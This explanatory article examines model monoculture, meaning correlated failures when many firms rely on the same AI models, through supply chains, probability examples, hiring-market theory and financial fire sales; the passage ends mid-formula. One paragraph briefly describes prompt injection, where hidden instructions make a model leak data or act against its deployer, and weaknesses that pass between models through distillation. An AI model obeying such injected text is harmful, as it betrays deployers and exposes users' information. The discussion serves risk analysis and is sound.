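# Model monoculture: correlated failures when many firms depend on the same AI models

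## How many firms come to depend on the same AI model

Model monoculture occurs when many organisations rely on the same artificial intelligence (AI) model, or on models so similar that they behave as one. The term mostly concerns general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Under the European Union's AI Act, the company that develops such a model and places it on the market is its *provider*. An organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a bank, a hospital or an electricity-grid operator, is a *deployer*.

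The opposite of monoculture is polyculture, in which deployers rely on different models whose errors are at least partly independent. The worry about monoculture is *correlated failures*, meaning failures that occur together at several deployers more often than they would if they were independent. Monoculture can cause these without making any single deployer fail more often. If one bank's payment screening breaks down, its customers can pay from an account at another bank, unless the screening has broken down at every bank at the same time.

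### Origins of the idea

The term "monoculture" comes from farming. A field sown with one variety is cheap to plant and harvest, but a disease that can kill one plant can kill them all. In 1970 a fungal blight destroyed roughly 15% of the United States maize crop because most of the country's hybrid maize carried the same inherited trait, which made it vulnerable to the fungus.

Computer security researchers borrowed the comparison in the early 2000s, after a series of worms spread through machines running Microsoft software. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Daniel Geer and six co-authors argued that the dominance of one operating system was itself a hazard, because an attacker could use one program to break into most of the world's computers. Defenders of standardisation answered that one platform is easier to patch and administer than many.

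The argument reached machine learning in 2021, when Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published a mathematical model of firms that rank job applicants with one shared algorithm. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues extended the concern to foundation models (a research term close to the AI Act's "general-purpose AI model"). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) recounts their reasoning that a shared base model passes its biases to every application built on it. Bommasani and colleagues also included shared components, such as a common training dataset. *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes the hypothesis as one about "reliance on the same algorithms or algorithmic components".

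Hedden and Raghavan (2026) have since cautioned, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, that a quick analogy with agriculture should convince nobody that algorithmic monoculture is bad. This seems fair, because the two cases differ in important ways. Blight spreads from plant to plant, whereas a flaw in a model is present in every deployment from the start. A farmer has to wait a season to sow another variety, while a provider that runs a model on its own servers can fix or break it for every customer within hours.

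### From provider to deployer

A deployer can reach a model in several ways. The most direct is hosted access, in which the provider runs the model on its own servers and the deployer's software sends requests and receives answers over the internet. Many deployers instead get access through a cloud platform from which they already rent computing power, such as Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud. Deployers can also buy a product, such as a customer-service tool, from a software vendor that has built the model into it. Those with enough skill and hardware can download an open-weight model, one whose learned parameters the provider has published, and run it on their own machines.

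These routes form long chains. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract who supplies whom from more than 13,000 public documents, collected by starting from searches on 36 model providers. The resulting network includes about 9,700 organisations. In one small part of it, IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft Azure. In August 2026 IBM announced that it was embedding OpenAI's models in the platform through which it delivers consulting services, so a client of IBM can come to depend on OpenAI through its contract with IBM. The network is based on English-language news, press releases and company blogs, which leave out private deals, and it is densest around the big providers. It shows that such chains exist,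 but not how many banks or hospitals are at the end of each.

A bank may depend on a model that it never chose. Suppose it buys complaint-handling software from one vendor and fraud-screening software from another, partly to avoid relying on a single supplier. Both vendors send their requests to the same language model, one directly and the other through a cloud platform, and the bank has no contract with the model's provider. Either vendor may have switched models since the purchase without changing anything the bank's staff can see. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes organisations as using AI "consciously or passively", and enterprise software is one way they use it passively.

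Financial regulators call a supplier in this hidden position an *nth-party* service provider, meaning a company somewhere in a supplier's own supply chain that supports the service a bank finally receives. The term appears in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. The report divides the supply chain of generative AI into five layers (chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and the applications that people use) and finds that chips are the most concentrated. *Concentration risk*, the risk that comes from depending on few suppliers, can arise at any layer, and variety at one layer does not remove it at another. For example, two hospitals that use different models on the same cloud platform still both depend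 on that platform.

Nobody has a full view of these dependencies. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which around half of the responding financial firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used. Even a firm that knows its own dependencies cannot know its competitors'. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) identifies the core of the problem as a shared dependency on the same few external models, which no single firm in a sector can see or remove with its own controls. Outside researchers have had similar difficulty. Connor Toups, lead author of a 2023 audit of commercial AI systems, told Stanford HAI that his team did not know where those systems were in use or who the downstream users were.

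Most of the banks sampled in 13 European Central Bank workshops used their own models for credit decisions and fraud detection, and tended to host them with cloud companies. For those tasks, banks more often depend on the same cloud companies than on the same model. Generative AI is different because of its cost. The Financial Stability Board observes that a financial institution often must either use someone else's pre-trained model or do without generative AI.

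### Four ways of failing together

The simplest joint failure occurs when the model becomes unavailable. The provider may suffer an outage, retire the model, go bankrupt or lose the legal right to serve a country. The Bank of England describes a scenario in which customer-facing services at many firms rely on one or a few outside vendors' models, and an outage stops time-critical payments across the sector. Such a failure is easy to notice, and a deployer with a tested substitute can switch to it. But if twenty firms have all chosen the same fallback provider, that provider may be unable to handle their traffic when they all switch at once.

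A shared model can also stay online but make the same errors at every firm that uses it. Shelby calls one form of this silent degradation. A credit model may keep scoring applications on time while its scores become less accurate, because the applicants have changed or an upstream provider has altered the underlying model. Monitoring that only checks for downtime will miss this. A bank that compares its lending decisions with its competitors' will miss it too, because competitors using the same model have made the same mistake. The Bank of England fears that an unknown error in widely used components could lead many lenders to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit, and it likens this to the collective mispricing of risk before the 2008 financial crisis. Its example concerns open-source components. Running a downloaded model on its own machines protects a bank from the provider's outages,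 but not from errors in the model, which everyone else who downloaded it shares.

Uniformity also helps attackers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or message that a language model will read, so that the model leaks confidential information or takes an action its deployer did not want. Text that works against one deployment of a model has a good chance of working against others, although each deployer's own safeguards make some difference. The weakness can persist even after a firm changes models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points to distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one, as a way for exploitable defects to pass unnoticed from the large model to its imitators. Monoculture is more dangerous under attack than in an accident because an attacker can search for a weakness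 that most targets share and choose when to exploit it.

Finally, deployers can do harm together even when no model has malfunctioned. If many investment firms consult the same model while prices are falling and it advises each of them to sell, every sale may be sensible for the firm that makes it, but together the sales push prices down further. A firm's own tests will not find this combined effect, because they check whether the advice was good for that firm, whose own sale hardly moves prices.

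In finance, a *common exposure* is a holding or dependency that many institutions share, so that one shock hits all of them. Banks that have never lent to each other can still have a common exposure if they all hold the same bond or use the same model.

### Twenty firms in one week

Correlation between firms' failures can matter a lot without changing the average number of failures. If twenty firms each have a 2% chance of a failure in any given week, the expected number of failures is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 a week. This holds whether the firms fail for separate reasons or the same one, because the expected value of a sum does not depend on how its parts are related.

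If the causes are independent, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The chance that exactly *k* firms fail is C(20, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(20 − *k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* firms out of twenty. Adding this up for every *k* from 10 to 20 gives a chance of about 1.6 in a trillion that ten or more fail in the same week, or about once in twelve billion years. If all twenty instead depend on one model that fails in 2% of weeks, either all of them fail or none do, so the chance of ten or more failing is 2%, or about once a year.

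Most real cases lie somewhere between fully independent and fully shared failures. Suppose each firm fails in 2% of weeks, with 0.5 percentage points coming from a common cause and 1.5 from the firm's own problems. Ten or more firms then fail together in about 0.5% of weeks, or about once every four years.

| Cause of the failures | Expected failures a week | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more |
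|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.4 | 33% | 1.6 in a trillion |
| One shared cause | 0.4 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5% common, 1.5% own | 0.4 | 26% | 0.5% |

In the mixed case, practically all of the risk of a joint failure comes from the common cause. The firms' own problems alone would make ten or more of them fail in roughly one week in ten trillion. A firm that reduces its own share of the risk benefits, but it barely changes the chance of a joint failure.

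The third column shows why experience can mislead. A sector that relies on one model can have a better record than one whose firms fail independently, until the week all its firms fail together. Under independence, at least one firm fails in a third of all weeks, so the sector regularly has small failures to learn from. With one shared cause, 98% of weeks pass without any failure, and there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the twenty firms fails in a whole year.

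The 2% and 0.5% are assumptions that keep the arithmetic easy, and the true share of failures due to common causes is hard to estimate. The calculation also treats a failure as a yes-or-no event that has no effect on the other firms' chances of failing. That suits outages better than market reactions, where one firm's sale makes the next firm's loss more likely.

### One shared model or several similar ones

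Firms that use different suppliers may still depend on similar models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish single-model risk, which comes from the wide adoption of one model, from multi-model risk, in which several models fail together. They treat both as forms of systemic risk, the risk that a whole system breaks down rather than single institutions (the AI Act defines the term more narrowly). *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists reasons why models from different providers can be similar: most use the same basic design, the transformer; their training data overlap, since many draw on the same public archives of web pages; and their providers refine them by similar methods, such as training on human ratings of their answers.

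A second provider protects a firm against outages and withdrawals, because similar models from two providers do not go offline together unless both depend on something further up the supply chain, such as the same cloud platform. It protects against a shared error, a transferable attack or a shared reaction to the same news only to the extent that the two models differ.

If the twenty firms are split evenly between two unrelated models, each of which fails in 2% of weeks, the chance that all twenty fail together in a given week falls from 2% to 0.04%. The chance that ten or more fail rises from 2% to about 4%, because the failure of either model is now enough. Whether two models are safer than one therefore depends on how large a joint failure the sector can bear. With four unrelated models and five firms on each, ten or more firms fail together in about 0.23% of weeks. If half of each model's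 failures come from a fault common to all four, that figure rises to about 1.1%. Roughly half of the protection gained by moving from one model to four is then lost, although the firms still buy from four separate providers.

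## Economic theory: what happens when competitors use one algorithm

The twenty-firm calculation assumed that a shared model fails as often as the separate models it replaces, so sharing only changes when failures happen. Economic theorists have asked whether firms that share a model make worse decisions even when it doesn't fail. Most of this work is about hiring, where firms compete for the same people and each person can take only one job. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that two firms can each have good reasons to switch to the same, more accurate algorithm and end up with worse employees on average.

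### Two firms and one ranking

In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. A firm can rank the candidates with its own private evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or buy a ranking from a single algorithm vendor. The algorithm is more accurate, but every firm that buys it gets the same ranking. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its own list.

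Suppose, for example, that three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0, and that rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings in which each misordered pair of candidates multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor below 1. The factor is 0.5 for the firms' own evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm, so an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60% of the time. The table gives the expected value of a firm's hire, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

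| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm is better off with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms buy it. They then get 6.18 each on average, instead of the 6.21 they would have got by keeping their own evaluators. The firm that hires first gains (7.36 instead of 7.14), but the firm that hires second loses more (5.00 instead of 5.27). A second firm with its own evaluator may spot a good candidate whom the first firm overlooked, but a candidate whom the shared algorithm wrongly puts at the bottom is at the bottom for both firms.

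Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road lengthens everyone's journey. They prove that it can happen at any level of human accuracy, provided two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list must still be worth more on average than the second. A firm hiring second then does better with an independent ranking than with its rival's. Second, a firm hiring second must do better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates remain.

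The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. If a firm's rival uses it, the firm prefers its own evaluator, because an independent ranking is useful. If the algorithm were perfect, the firm would prefer the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well with either. But it would do better with its own evaluator if the rival also used a human evaluator, who would leave better candidates behind. So at that accuracy, two firms using the algorithm do worse than two firms using human evaluators. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, both firms strictly prefer to adopt it, even though they would still do better if neither did.

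The range of accuracy in which this happens can be narrow. In the three-candidate example, both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only if it ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, sharing it benefits everyone. The losses are small too. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the firms' total falls by about 4%, and in another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. For one common type of noise (the Plackett–Luce model), sharing makes no difference. With 15 candidates and another type of noise, a firm can do better by copying its rival's list than by using an equally accurate list of its own. Kleinberg and Raghavan worry that nobody would notice such small losses, which can persist for years without a shock to draw attention to them.

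### A market with many firms

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, replaced the two firms with a large market and found a much larger advantage from independence. In their model, many applicants compete for a smaller, fixed number of jobs, spread evenly over the firms. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus random noise. Under monoculture all firms see the same noisy score, while under polyculture each firm sees a score with its own noise. Applicants also have preferences among firms. The market settles into a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have. Every firm ends up with the same cutoff and makes offers to everyone who scores above it, and each applicant takes the offer they like best.

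Under polyculture, an applicant needs only one firm to score them above the cutoff, so their highest score decides whether they get a job. With many firms, that score is a good guide to merit. Suppose the noise in each score is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5. A single score then differs from the true value with a standard deviation of 0.29. The best of 25 independent scores overshoots the true value by about 0.46, but with a standard deviation of less than 0.04. Because almost everyone's best score is too high by almost the same amount, ranking applicants by their best scores puts them nearly in the right order. As the number of firms grows, the chance of a job approaches 1 for applicants who deserve one and 0 for the rest, even though the firms share no information. Under monoculture, adding firms does not reduce the errors. With enough firms, polyculture therefore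 selects better applicants even if each firm's own evaluation is much noisier than the shared algorithm.

This result depends on the shape of the noise. The highest of many draws has to settle ever closer to its expected value as the number of draws grows, a property Peng and Garg call maximum concentration. Uniform and normal noise have this property, as does, roughly, any noise with a thinner upper tail than an exponential distribution. For long-tailed noise, Peng and Garg's *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024) proves the opposite result, that with many firms every applicant has about the same chance of a place, whatever their merit. An applicant's best score is then usually one firm's wild overestimate, which any applicant might receive. The case for polyculture in this model therefore depends on how often evaluators wildly overrate people, which is an empirical question.

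Monoculture also benefits some applicants. Everyone who gets a job under it gets their first choice, because a score high enough for one firm is high enough for all. Applicants also gain nothing by sending more applications, whereas under polyculture each extra application gives them another chance at a favorable scoring error. Peng and Garg point out that in American college admissions, applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

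### How large the loss can be

Firms in Peng and Garg's model cannot choose whether to share an algorithm. If they could, a firm that saw an advantage in an independent evaluation would get one, which limits the damage. The limit can be measured by the price of anarchy, which is the best total the firms could reach with the available rankings, divided by the worst total at which no firm would gain by switching alone. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that this ratio is at most two for any number of firms and any menu of private and shared rankings, and that no smaller bound holds in every case. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.)

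Their proof compares the best arrangement with an equilibrium. At equilibrium, each person a firm would hire in the best arrangement has either been hired by another firm before that firm's turn or is still available. If the people already hired account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total is at least half as well, because it includes them. Otherwise, the people still available account for more than half. Each firm could then switch to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement and expect at least its share of what is available. No firm gains by switching at equilibrium, so together the firms must already expect more than half of the best total.

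The bound requires that no hire has a negative value and that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to order them correctly as incorrectly. Biased rankings weaken it. If the correct order is only 80% as likely as the incorrect one for some pairs, the bound rises from 2 to about 2.6. If rankings can be wrong in arbitrary ways, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

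In the fullest defence of monoculture, a 2026 paper, Hedden and Raghavan (who also co-wrote the 2021 paradox) conclude that the option to share a technology can do only modest harm if firms choose rationally. The guarantee of half the best possible total is weak support for "modest" by itself, but the small losses in worked examples are better support. The argument also assumes that firms know when they are sharing, and a bank that uses a model only through its software vendors may not know this.

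### Who is left without a job

A different objection concerns the people whom the algorithm judges. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) note that human hiring managers are often arbitrary. One might interview only people who enjoy puns. They argue that this does not usually wrong anybody, since an applicant has no general right to a sensible hiring process and can try elsewhere. But when one system replaces a thousand managers, a person it misjudges may be shut out of a whole sector for no good reason. In their view, this is wrong because the exclusion is systematic. The wrong can persist even when an algorithm passes the usual tests of fairness between groups, because the algorithm can still keep misjudging the same individuals.

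Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to measure this in *Picking on the Same Person*. In their terms, a person suffers a *systemic failure* if every decision-maker fails them. They divide the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, all three would fail 0.1% of people. If the observed rate is 2%, the ratio is 20. They then tested whether systems that share components have higher ratios. On three datasets from fairness research, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio. Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results, which depended heavily on how developers adapted the model. Training a small add-on to an otherwise frozen model made outcomes more alike than retraining the whole model did.

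Hedden and Raghavan reply that a job candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another that uses the same algorithm, because the first firm's runner-up may be the top remaining candidate at the next. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people go without a job under monoculture as under polyculture, a point Peng and Garg had already made. Monoculture would shut out more people only if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score, which amounts to assuming that there are more jobs under polyculture.

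They illustrate this with three candidates (A, B and C) and two firms that hire one person each, with Firm 1 going first. Three people can be ranked in six ways. If both firms use the same ranking, C goes without a job when ranked last, which happens in two of the six rankings (A, B, C and B, A, C). If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. Firm 1 hires A in two of its rankings, and Firm 2 then hires B over C in three of its six, so C misses out in 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. C misses out in another 6 pairs when Firm 1 hires B. The total is 12 of the 36 pairs, which is again one in three.

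When the firms rank independently, C misses out in 12 of the 36 pairs of rankings. Both firms rank C last in only 4 of those 12. In the other 8, C misses out even though at least one firm ranks C higher. For example, Firm 1 might rank C second and take A, and Firm 2 might then prefer B to C.

The count treats all rankings as equally likely, which is reasonable only for someone who knows nothing about the algorithms. With more knowledge, the comparison can favor either monoculture or polyculture. If every available algorithm puts some social group at the very bottom, monoculture will certainly exclude a group, while polyculture may not. If none does, monoculture cannot exclude a whole group, but polyculture still might. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture would leave the same people jobless year after year, because any decent algorithm responds to new credentials and recent performance.

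Their reply refutes the claim that monoculture puts more people out of work. Part of Creel and Hellman's complaint still stands, because it concerns who is shut out and why. Peng and Garg's model supports them on this point, since it shows that monoculture is more likely to exclude people whom firms would have hired if they could see everyone's true value. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture would exclude different people than a market where firms use different algorithms, but they see no compelling reason to think exclusion under monoculture is worse.

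### Pooling the evaluators

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of accuracy more seriously than the exclusion objection. They respond that polyculture works by bringing more information into the market, and that a single algorithm could use the same information better. They simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates whose true values were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Under monoculture, all firms saw the same estimate of each candidate, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5. Under polyculture, each firm had its own estimate with the same amount of noise. Under a third system, which they call ensemble monoculture, all firms used the average of the polyculture firms' estimates.

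The ensemble did best for every number of firms tested, followed closely by polyculture, with ordinary monoculture some way behind. This held both when firms took turns hiring one person each and when firms with ten jobs each made offers simultaneously. The ensemble did best because every hiring decision used the average of the firms' estimates, whereas in the polyculture each decision used only one firm's estimate. With 25 firms, averaging cuts the noise from 0.5 to 0.1.

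Such a pooled algorithm would be hard to build. If one vendor gives candidates a personality test and another reads their social media, a central vendor would have to do both at full cost, though each may add little to the other. The paper acknowledges that pooling may be infeasible, and that pooling the judgements of human hiring managers would require continuing to ask them all, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

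They also point out that the 2021 and 2023 models overstate the benefits of polyculture by assuming that separate evaluators make independent mistakes. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Algorithms also learn from overlapping data. Later experiments have measured how often language models' errors coincide.

### Too little exploration

Perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, in Hedden and Raghavan's view, is that it can keep people from discovering better options. They had to develop this objection largely themselves. If everyone follows one source of advice that always recommends whatever looks best so far, nobody tries the alternatives or learns that one of them was better.

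One model of monoculture is a bandit problem, in which people choose between two options that each succeed with some unknown probability. People arrive one at a time and pick the option with the better record so far. Under monoculture, everyone sees the whole record. Under polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's record, plus a few starting samples that everyone shares. Either system fails if an observer who saw all the records at the end could not tell which option was better. In simulations with 1,000 people, monoculture failed more often than polyculture, and polyculture did better with more groups. A mathematical proof also shows that monoculture fails more often whenever the process runs long enough.

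The proof relies on lock-in, where people abandon the better option for good after an unlucky start, so its record never improves. Suppose that, given the starting samples, this happens to a single group 10% of the time. Under monoculture, the final observer is then wrong 10% of the time. With three independent groups, the observer is wrong only if all three lock in to the worse option, which happens 0.1% of the time. If at least one group settles on each option, the observer has plenty of data on both.

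However, each group under polyculture is just as likely to get stuck as the single group under monoculture. Polyculture improves the total stock of information, but this benefits people only if somebody compares the groups' records and tells them the result.

The problem is smaller in hiring because firms cannot all hire the same favourite, so they have to try lower-ranked candidates. In a second simulation, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, polyculture still produced better hires than ordinary monoculture, and its accumulated data better identified the best candidates. An ensemble monoculture produced better hires than either and matched polyculture at identifying the best candidates. Hedden and Raghavan add that large platforms such as Google and Netflix deliberately show some results that do not look best, and that a few users with unusual tastes or a willingness to take risks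 can generate enough variety for everyone.

### From scarce jobs to simultaneous breakdown

In all the hiring models, the number of places is fixed, so a place denied to one applicant goes to another. But when a bank's fraud filter wrongly blocks a payment, no other customer's payment goes through in its place. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this limit. They give the example of film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor, and agree that strict monoculture there would probably exclude more people. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. They count lending among the settings with fixed places because creditors have a certain amount of money to lend, but that seems doubtful in a crisis, when lenders who all misjudge the same risks may all stop lending.

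The exclusion reply therefore fails for breakdowns. When two firms each hire one of three candidates, exactly one person is always left out, but the number of people a breakdown affects is not fixed, as the example of the twenty firms showed. Suppose a shop accepts payment through either of two banks, every customer has an account at both, and each bank's filter wrongly blocks 10% of customers. If the filters err independently, 1% of customers cannot pay, compared with 10% if both banks use the same filter. Bommasani and colleagues' ratio captures this difference (it is 10 here), and it suits breakdowns better than hiring, where a rejection partly depends on whom other firms have already taken.

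Polyculture does not always make a service more reliable, though. The customer in the shop needs only one working bank, but a transfer between two banks needs both. If each bank's system is down 2% of the time, independent outages stop the transfer about 4% of the time, while shared outages stop it 2% of the time. Peng and Garg's result is a very strong version of the shop customer's case, because one favourable score out of many is enough to get a job. It has little bearing on services that need every component to work.

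The factor-of-two bound does not carry over to failures of shared software. Half of its proof relies on the fact that when a rival hires the person a firm would have hired, the rival still gets that person's work. When a hospital and its neighbour both lose the same triage software, neither makes up for the other's loss.

The firms' incentives may also be worse than in the 2021 model, where a firm that copies a rival is left with the second name on the same list, which gives some firms a reason to stay independent. A bank that fails alone loses customers to its competitors, but if all the banks fail together, the customers have nowhere to go. A bank that cares mostly about its market share may therefore prefer to fail alongside its rivals. This is an inference that none of these papers models.

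Ensembles protect against errors more than against outages. Averaging 25 estimates removes most of the noise, but if all firms get the average from one vendor, that vendor's outage still stops them all. Hedden and Raghavan's simulations do not include outages, so they cannot show whether the gain in accuracy would be worth the added dependence on one vendor.

Hedden and Raghavan discuss gaming, which comes close to an attack. A candidate who learns to fool one algorithm can fool every firm that uses it. They answer that under polyculture a candidate could still pick one firm and fool its algorithm. This is a good answer for a candidate, who needs only one job, but not for an attacker who wants to disrupt a whole sector.

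The exploration argument is the one that applies best to choosing an AI provider, because any number of firms can pick the same provider, just as any number of people can pick the same option in the two-option model. If every firm picks the provider with the best record so far, a provider with an unlucky start may lose its customers for good, and firms never learn whether it was as good as the favourite. Firms do have other ways of learning, such as published tests, and some will try a rival because of its price. But if a sector had converged in this way and then lost its favourite provider, its firms would have to choose a replacement from among models that few of them had ever used.

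## Models and simulations of finance: common exposure and simultaneous reactions

When a fund sells a share, the price falls a little for everyone else who owns it, and those losses can make others sell too. The hiring models have no equivalent effect, because one firm's choice never makes the remaining candidates worse at their jobs. Economists were studying how such selling brings down many institutions at once long before any of those institutions used language models, so the theory is well developed. Researchers have also begun to test it by letting AI models trade.

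### From a small fall in prices to a large one

Suppose a fund owns shares worth $100 million, bought with $90 million of borrowed money and $10 million of its own. Its lenders limit its holdings to ten times its own money. If the shares fall by 2%, the holdings are worth $98 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $8 million. It may now hold only $80 million of shares, so it has to sell $18 million worth, about 18% of its portfolio.

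One fund selling this way barely moves the price, but if many funds own the same shares and have borrowed on the same terms, they all sell on the same day. If their sales push the price down by another 1%, the fund's remaining $80 million becomes $79.2 million, its own money falls to $7.2 million, and it has to sell another $7.2 million. Economists call such forced selling at falling prices a *fire sale*. An investor without debts would have lost 3% and could have waited for the price to recover.

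Because the funds' portfolios are similar, all the funds are exposed to the first fall in price, and each is then exposed to the others' sales.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Something like this seems to have happened in the second week of August 2007. Quantitative equity funds use computer models to choose shares, buying some and betting against others so that market-wide rises and falls roughly cancel out. Many of these funds lost heavily within a few days, although the overall stock market moved much less than their losses would suggest.

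Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo investigated the episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2011). They could not see the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type on historical prices and looked at when it lost money. They inferred from these results that at least one large fund had probably sold a portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. On their account, the sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of those funds then cut their positions too. Prices largely recovered by the end of the week, as one would expect if forced selling rather than bad news about the companies had moved them.

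The funds had arrived at similar positions even though they had built their own models, kept them secret from each other, and had no common supplier whose failure could explain the losses. They had drawn on much the same published research and price data in search of the same kind of profit. A fund could not discover the overlap in positions by testing its model on past prices, because the prices did not show how many rivals now held the same shares. Firms can therefore develop the kind of monoculture that matters for a fire sale without sharing anything they would recognise as a dependency.

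### Diversification that makes banks alike

The economist Wolf Wagner argued in 2010 that diversification, the standard protection for a single bank, can make crises more likely. To illustrate, suppose there are two banks and two kinds of loan, to homeowners and to companies. The yearly gain or loss on each kind is independent of the other and follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5%. A bank fails if it loses more than 10% in a year.

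| How the banks divide their loans | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank makes only one kind of loan | 2.28% | 0.05% |
| One bank splits 60/40, the other 40/60 | 0.28% | 0.15% |
| Both banks split 50/50 | 0.23% | 0.23% |

If each bank specialises in a different kind of loan, a given bank fails about once in 44 years, and both fail in the same year about once in 1,900. If both split their loans evenly between the two kinds, a gain on one often offsets a loss on the other, and each bank fails only about once in 430 years. But the banks then have identical portfolios and always fail together, so a joint failure is four and a half times as likely as when they specialise.

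Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much worse a joint failure is. If it cost only as much as two separate failures, an even split would be best, because it prevents so many individual failures. Wagner's argument relies on joint failures costing more than that. When one bank fails, the other can take over its customers and buy its loans, but when both fail, nobody with the right expertise is left to do so. In this example, complete specialisation is better than an even split only if a joint failure costs more than about 24 times as much as a single one. The middle row of the table is a more realistic alternative. Compared with an even split, it raises each bank's own risk by less than a fifth and cuts the risk of a joint failure by more than a third. Neither bank has a reason to choose it, though, because each would bear the extra risk itself while the benefit goes to the whole system.

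Firms face the same trade-off when they choose AI models. A lender that averages the outputs of the two best models will make fewer errors than one that relies on either alone, but if every lender averages the same two models, they will all be wrong about the same applicants. Hedden and Raghavan's ensemble, in which all firms use one pooled estimate, corresponds to the bottom row.

### The map drawn by the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee

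*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) is a report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that oversees the stability of the financial system as a whole. The report sorts the sources of financial crises into five types. Liquidity mismatch arises when banks fund long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time, which leaves the banks open to runs. Common exposure means that many institutions face the same risk, and interconnectedness means that they are tied together by debts and shared hubs. Lack of substitutability means that a service has so few suppliers that nobody could replace one that failed. Leverage is borrowing, which magnifies both booms and busts.

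They listed eleven features of current AI, plus two that AI might acquire in future, and marked which of these five sources each feature could worsen. They found that the difficulty of monitoring AI systems could worsen all five, and that provider concentration and model uniformity could each worsen four.

Firms with similar models take similar positions and react to news in similar ways, which makes the effects of leverage worse. If they then discover that the model is faulty, they may all abandon its recommended positions at once. Cecchetti and colleagues think AI makes such a rush more likely, because people tend to trust an algorithm blindly and then lose that trust faster than they would with a human adviser. Models can also underestimate rare disasters, because the past data they learn from contain few of them. If many firms use similar underestimates of an extreme loss, they will all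 take too much risk, and a run can start when better information arrives, even if the disaster never happens.

Concentration also leaves firms with few substitutes. A provider with thousands of customers becomes a hub, and if it gets into difficulty, those customers face high costs to switch. These problems are not entirely new. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that risk managers have always learned the same theory from the same textbooks, and that four suppliers already hold more than half the market for financial risk-management software.

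The map shows which connections are plausible but not how strong they are. Its makers warn that a feature connected to two sources could be more dangerous than one connected to four, yet their executive summary presents the features "in order of importance". (Google's NotebookLM, an AI tool, drafted the summary, and they edited it extensively.) They also note that the EU authorities responsible for financial stability have no powers over AI providers, because the providers are not financial institutions and most are based outside the EU. The committee's policy proposals therefore work largely through the financial firms that use AI.

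### An estimate of how much AI magnifies losses

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, tried to measure the strength of one such connection. In their model, each trader who uses AI receives an estimate of an asset's value that contains two errors, one specific to that trader and one shared by everyone who uses AI. With many traders, the individual errors cancel out, but the shared error moves the price however many traders there are.

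They add a feedback from prices to real values. When a company's share price is too low, lenders may charge the company more, so the mistake in the price makes the company worth less. AI systems then learn from the lower price and become more pessimistic. The strength of the loop is

r = φρβ / λ′,

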